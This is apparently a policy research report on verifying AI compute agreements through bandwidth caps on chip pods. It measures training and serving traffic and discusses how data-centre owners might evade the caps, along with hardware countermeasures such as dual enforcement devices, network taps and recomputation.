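| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Almost nothing, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
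| Generating images | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Generating videos | Less than images |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text and nearly 3,000 times as much as images. These ratios would have been a little lower with ordinary data parallelism, which keeps a full copy of the model in each server. The method used here split each model's parameters among all four chips, so the chips had to fetch parameters from each other as well as combine gradients.

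Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so much computing that there were long gaps between deliveries. Images came closest to the 1 MB/s limit. The servers were handling one request every two seconds, and twice that rate would probably have exceeded the limit. Even at the tested rate, an hour of uninterrupted generation at 700 KB/s would total 2.5 GB and trigger the alert for hourly totals. A rack of 72 newer chips could produce images far faster than a pair of A100s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore recommend setting the limit according to a pod's type of work and the number of requests it handles.

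The low-communication test trained the 8-billion-parameter model with 500 local steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The software still detected the run, because each exchange produced a spike more than 100 times the alert threshold. The test used a basic version of the method and did not establish whether a dangerous model could be trained with much less traffic.

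The experiment leaves many questions about real data centres unanswered. Companies often divide one large model among dozens of chips in many servers, and they use a substantial share of their chips for research experiments, which might not resemble either a full training run or a service for users. The team also didn't test other jobs that run on AI chips, such as weather simulation.

### An alert and a hard limit

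The software in the low-communication test didn't slow the exchange of data between the chips. They exchanged data at up to 200 MB/s, and the alert went off because of what they had sent. An alert is therefore a use rule, because the chips can still train together. The verifier depends on an accurate record and on somebody acting when it shows a violation.

A hard limit is a capability rule, so it restricts the chips whatever the traffic is for and works even if nobody monitors the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep the forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

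How much a cap delays training depends on the size of the model. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and sending them once at 1 MB/s takes about 4.4 hours. The next table compares this model with one of DeepSeek's size under three of the proposed caps.

| Cap | One exchange, 8 billion parameters | One exchange, 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 36 hours | 124 days |
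| 1 MB/s | 4.4 hours | 15.5 days |
| 125 MB/s | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

At 1 MB/s, the prototype's 400-step Llama run would need 74 days for communication if the chips exchanged data after every step. Low-communication training would slow down much less. If the chips took 500 local steps of ten seconds each between exchanges, they would compute for 83 minutes and then wait 4.4 hours, so the run would take about four times as long as on a fast network. That might not deter someone determined to train a small model. With the same settings, the 671-billion-parameter model would take roughly 270 times as long as on a fast network.

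The alert is therefore more useful than the hard limit against low-communication training of a small model, but the hard limit becomes more effective as the model grows. A regulator could use both. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hourly total is a useful addition to an alert on speed, because it counts short bursts that samples taken every 15 seconds can miss.

### Loading a model

Even an honest owner has to exceed the limit to load a model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the prototype is about 140 GB and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s.

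Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer arrangement than simply allowing occasional fast periods. The owner first puts the model on a server that the verifier trusts. The server sends the model into the pod at high speed only after the verifier confirms that the agreement allows it there.

Loading only brings data into a pod, while pods that train together also have to send data out. Scher and Thiergart propose separate limits for each direction, so a regulator could relax the incoming limit and keep the outgoing one tight. They estimate that a 128-chip pod generates about 17 KB/s of text, so the outgoing limit could be very low.

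### Trusting the equipment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable". The monitoring program runs on the owner's machines, so the owner controls what it reports. They think companies within one country could adopt it voluntarily to build confidence, with a few weeks' work by an engineer or two, but they don't see it as a defence against a hostile state.

Separate hardware at the edge of the pod would be harder for the owner to interfere with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of individual trays in a rack, and they describe the work as a success. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

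The owner may fear that a foreign device will leak secrets or shut the data centre down. Lucid Computing proposes putting two devices on the same cable, one made by each side. Data then has to pass through both, so the stricter limit applies and neither side has to trust the other's device to enforce it. The owner can also encrypt the data, because the devices only need to measure how much passes through to enforce a speed limit.

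The devices have to cover every connection, but the prototype monitored only the main network card and the links inside each server. Proving that no other route exists requires inspections and sealed enclosures. The faster a missed connection is, the more it matters. A hidden channel of 1 KB/s would take about six months to carry 16 GB, so it would add almost nothing to a cap of 125 KB/s, while an overlooked network port could add much more.

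### Training inside a pod

A cap on data between groups of chips would not restrict a training run that fits within one group. On the assumptions behind the draft treaty, a pod of 128 H100s would reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months. Lucid Computing's figures imply that a 72-chip GB200 rack would reach it in about 40 days. The same rack would need 11 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the cap suits a rule about the very largest models much better than it suits the treaty.

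Smaller pods would help, but they also limit which models an owner can serve. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter. Scher and Thiergart point out that a regulator might want this limit, because it could use pods of four chips to verify that an owner isn't running very large models. If an owner is allowed to run them, its pods have to grow as the models do, and larger pods allow more training inside each one.

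Reinforcement learning also avoids much of the limit, because most of the work is inference, which the cap is meant to allow. The remaining obstacle is sending each new version of the model to the pods that generate attempts. A 64 GB copy, the size used in INTELLECT-2, would take six days to send at 125 KB/s but less than nine minutes at 125 MB/s. If models had to enter through a trusted server, the verifier would also see a series of unfamiliar versions. That check wouldn't help if one pod both updated the model and generated all the attempts.

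Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that a limit on exchanging gradients would affect only a small part of the work if developers came to spend most of their computing power generating data for models to learn from.

### Better training methods

Lucid Computing's design is meant to make joint training hard even for an owner who uses low-communication methods. It relies on training needing far more memory than serving. Lucid sizes each pod to serve a model of 6 trillion parameters, its estimate for a leading model, and aims to stop anyone from training a model ten times as large.

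At 8 bytes per parameter, training the larger model would need 480 TB of memory. A pod has 13.5 TB of fast memory, or 30.5 TB if the owner also uses the slower memory attached to the pod's ordinary processors. One copy of the model would therefore span 16 to 36 pods. Even in low-communication training, the frequent exchanges within each group of chips would then have to cross the slow connections between pods.

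The design also sends every request to a pod chosen at random, so a pod can't reliably pass its results to the one that holds the model's next layers. Lucid Computing estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long. Much of that slowdown depends on the random routing, since with the cap alone a well-compressed run would take only about 25 times as long. Inspectors would therefore have to protect the routing equipment as carefully as the cap.

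These estimates come from an AI research tool, and the company hasn't yet built or tested the design. The design would also change how developers work, because the pods could only run models. Web searches, code execution and most fine-tuning would have to happen elsewhere.

The estimate doesn't apply to models that fit in a pod. At Lucid Computing's own figure of 8 bytes per parameter, a rack could hold everything needed to train a 1.7-trillion-parameter model, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's. Pods could then use low-communication training as usual. The next table shows how much each cap would slow the training of a 671-billion-parameter model under the two combinations of settings considered earlier that send the least data, which need average rates of 61 MB/s and 3.7 MB/s. It assumes ten-second steps, pods large enough to hold the model, and chips that keep computing while they send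 data.

| Cap | Method that needs 61 MB/s | Method that needs 3.7 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 490 times as long | 30 times as long |
| 1 MB/s | 61 times as long | 3.7 times as long |
| 125 MB/s | No delay | No delay |

Nobody has shown that either combination works at this size. If the one that sends less data does, Scher and Thiergart's cap would no longer achieve the hundredfold delay they wanted. Restoring that delay would take a limit of about 37 KB/s, less than half of what they thought a pod needed for uncompressed text.

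Dividing a model's layers among pods looks less promising for an evader. Scher and Thiergart considered an unusually narrow model that passes 5,000 numbers per token from one pod to the next. At 125 KB/s, the model could process 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's was.

Scher and Thiergart thought better methods were unlikely to close the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for serving, although they expected the limit to need revising. Their prediction is harder to rely on given the 2026 figures, which show the gap shrinking. Training methods need less bandwidth than they did, while faster chips and image inputs have raised the amount that honest owners need.

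*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more sceptical still, arguing that limits on communication might hardly slow training, especially reinforcement learning, unless verifiers add stronger checks. One is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the owner's declared work and compares the results. Another tests whether the declared work fills a chip's memory, leaving no room for a hidden model. The essay first left open whether such checks could be ready at short notice, but a later note calls them feasible.

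Recomputation could also address training inside a pod. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, intercepted traffic could support a claim that no unreported training took place, even within a single server. But the verifier would need to record the content of the traffic, or at least a reliable fingerprint of it, which is difficult on fast links. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes unresolved questions about splitting the optical signals between AI chips and recommends starting with a demonstration limited to inference.

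Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that an ordinary server could fingerprint traffic fast enough to keep up with a 400 Gbit/s link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. A data centre would need roughly one such server for every link. A data processing unit took up less space but reached about 162 Gbit/s.

A cap would make this job much easier. At Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gbit/s, the same unit would have over 100 times the speed needed to fingerprint all the data crossing the edge of a pod. Lucid Computing says data centres could install its cap as a first phase while engineers develop recomputation.
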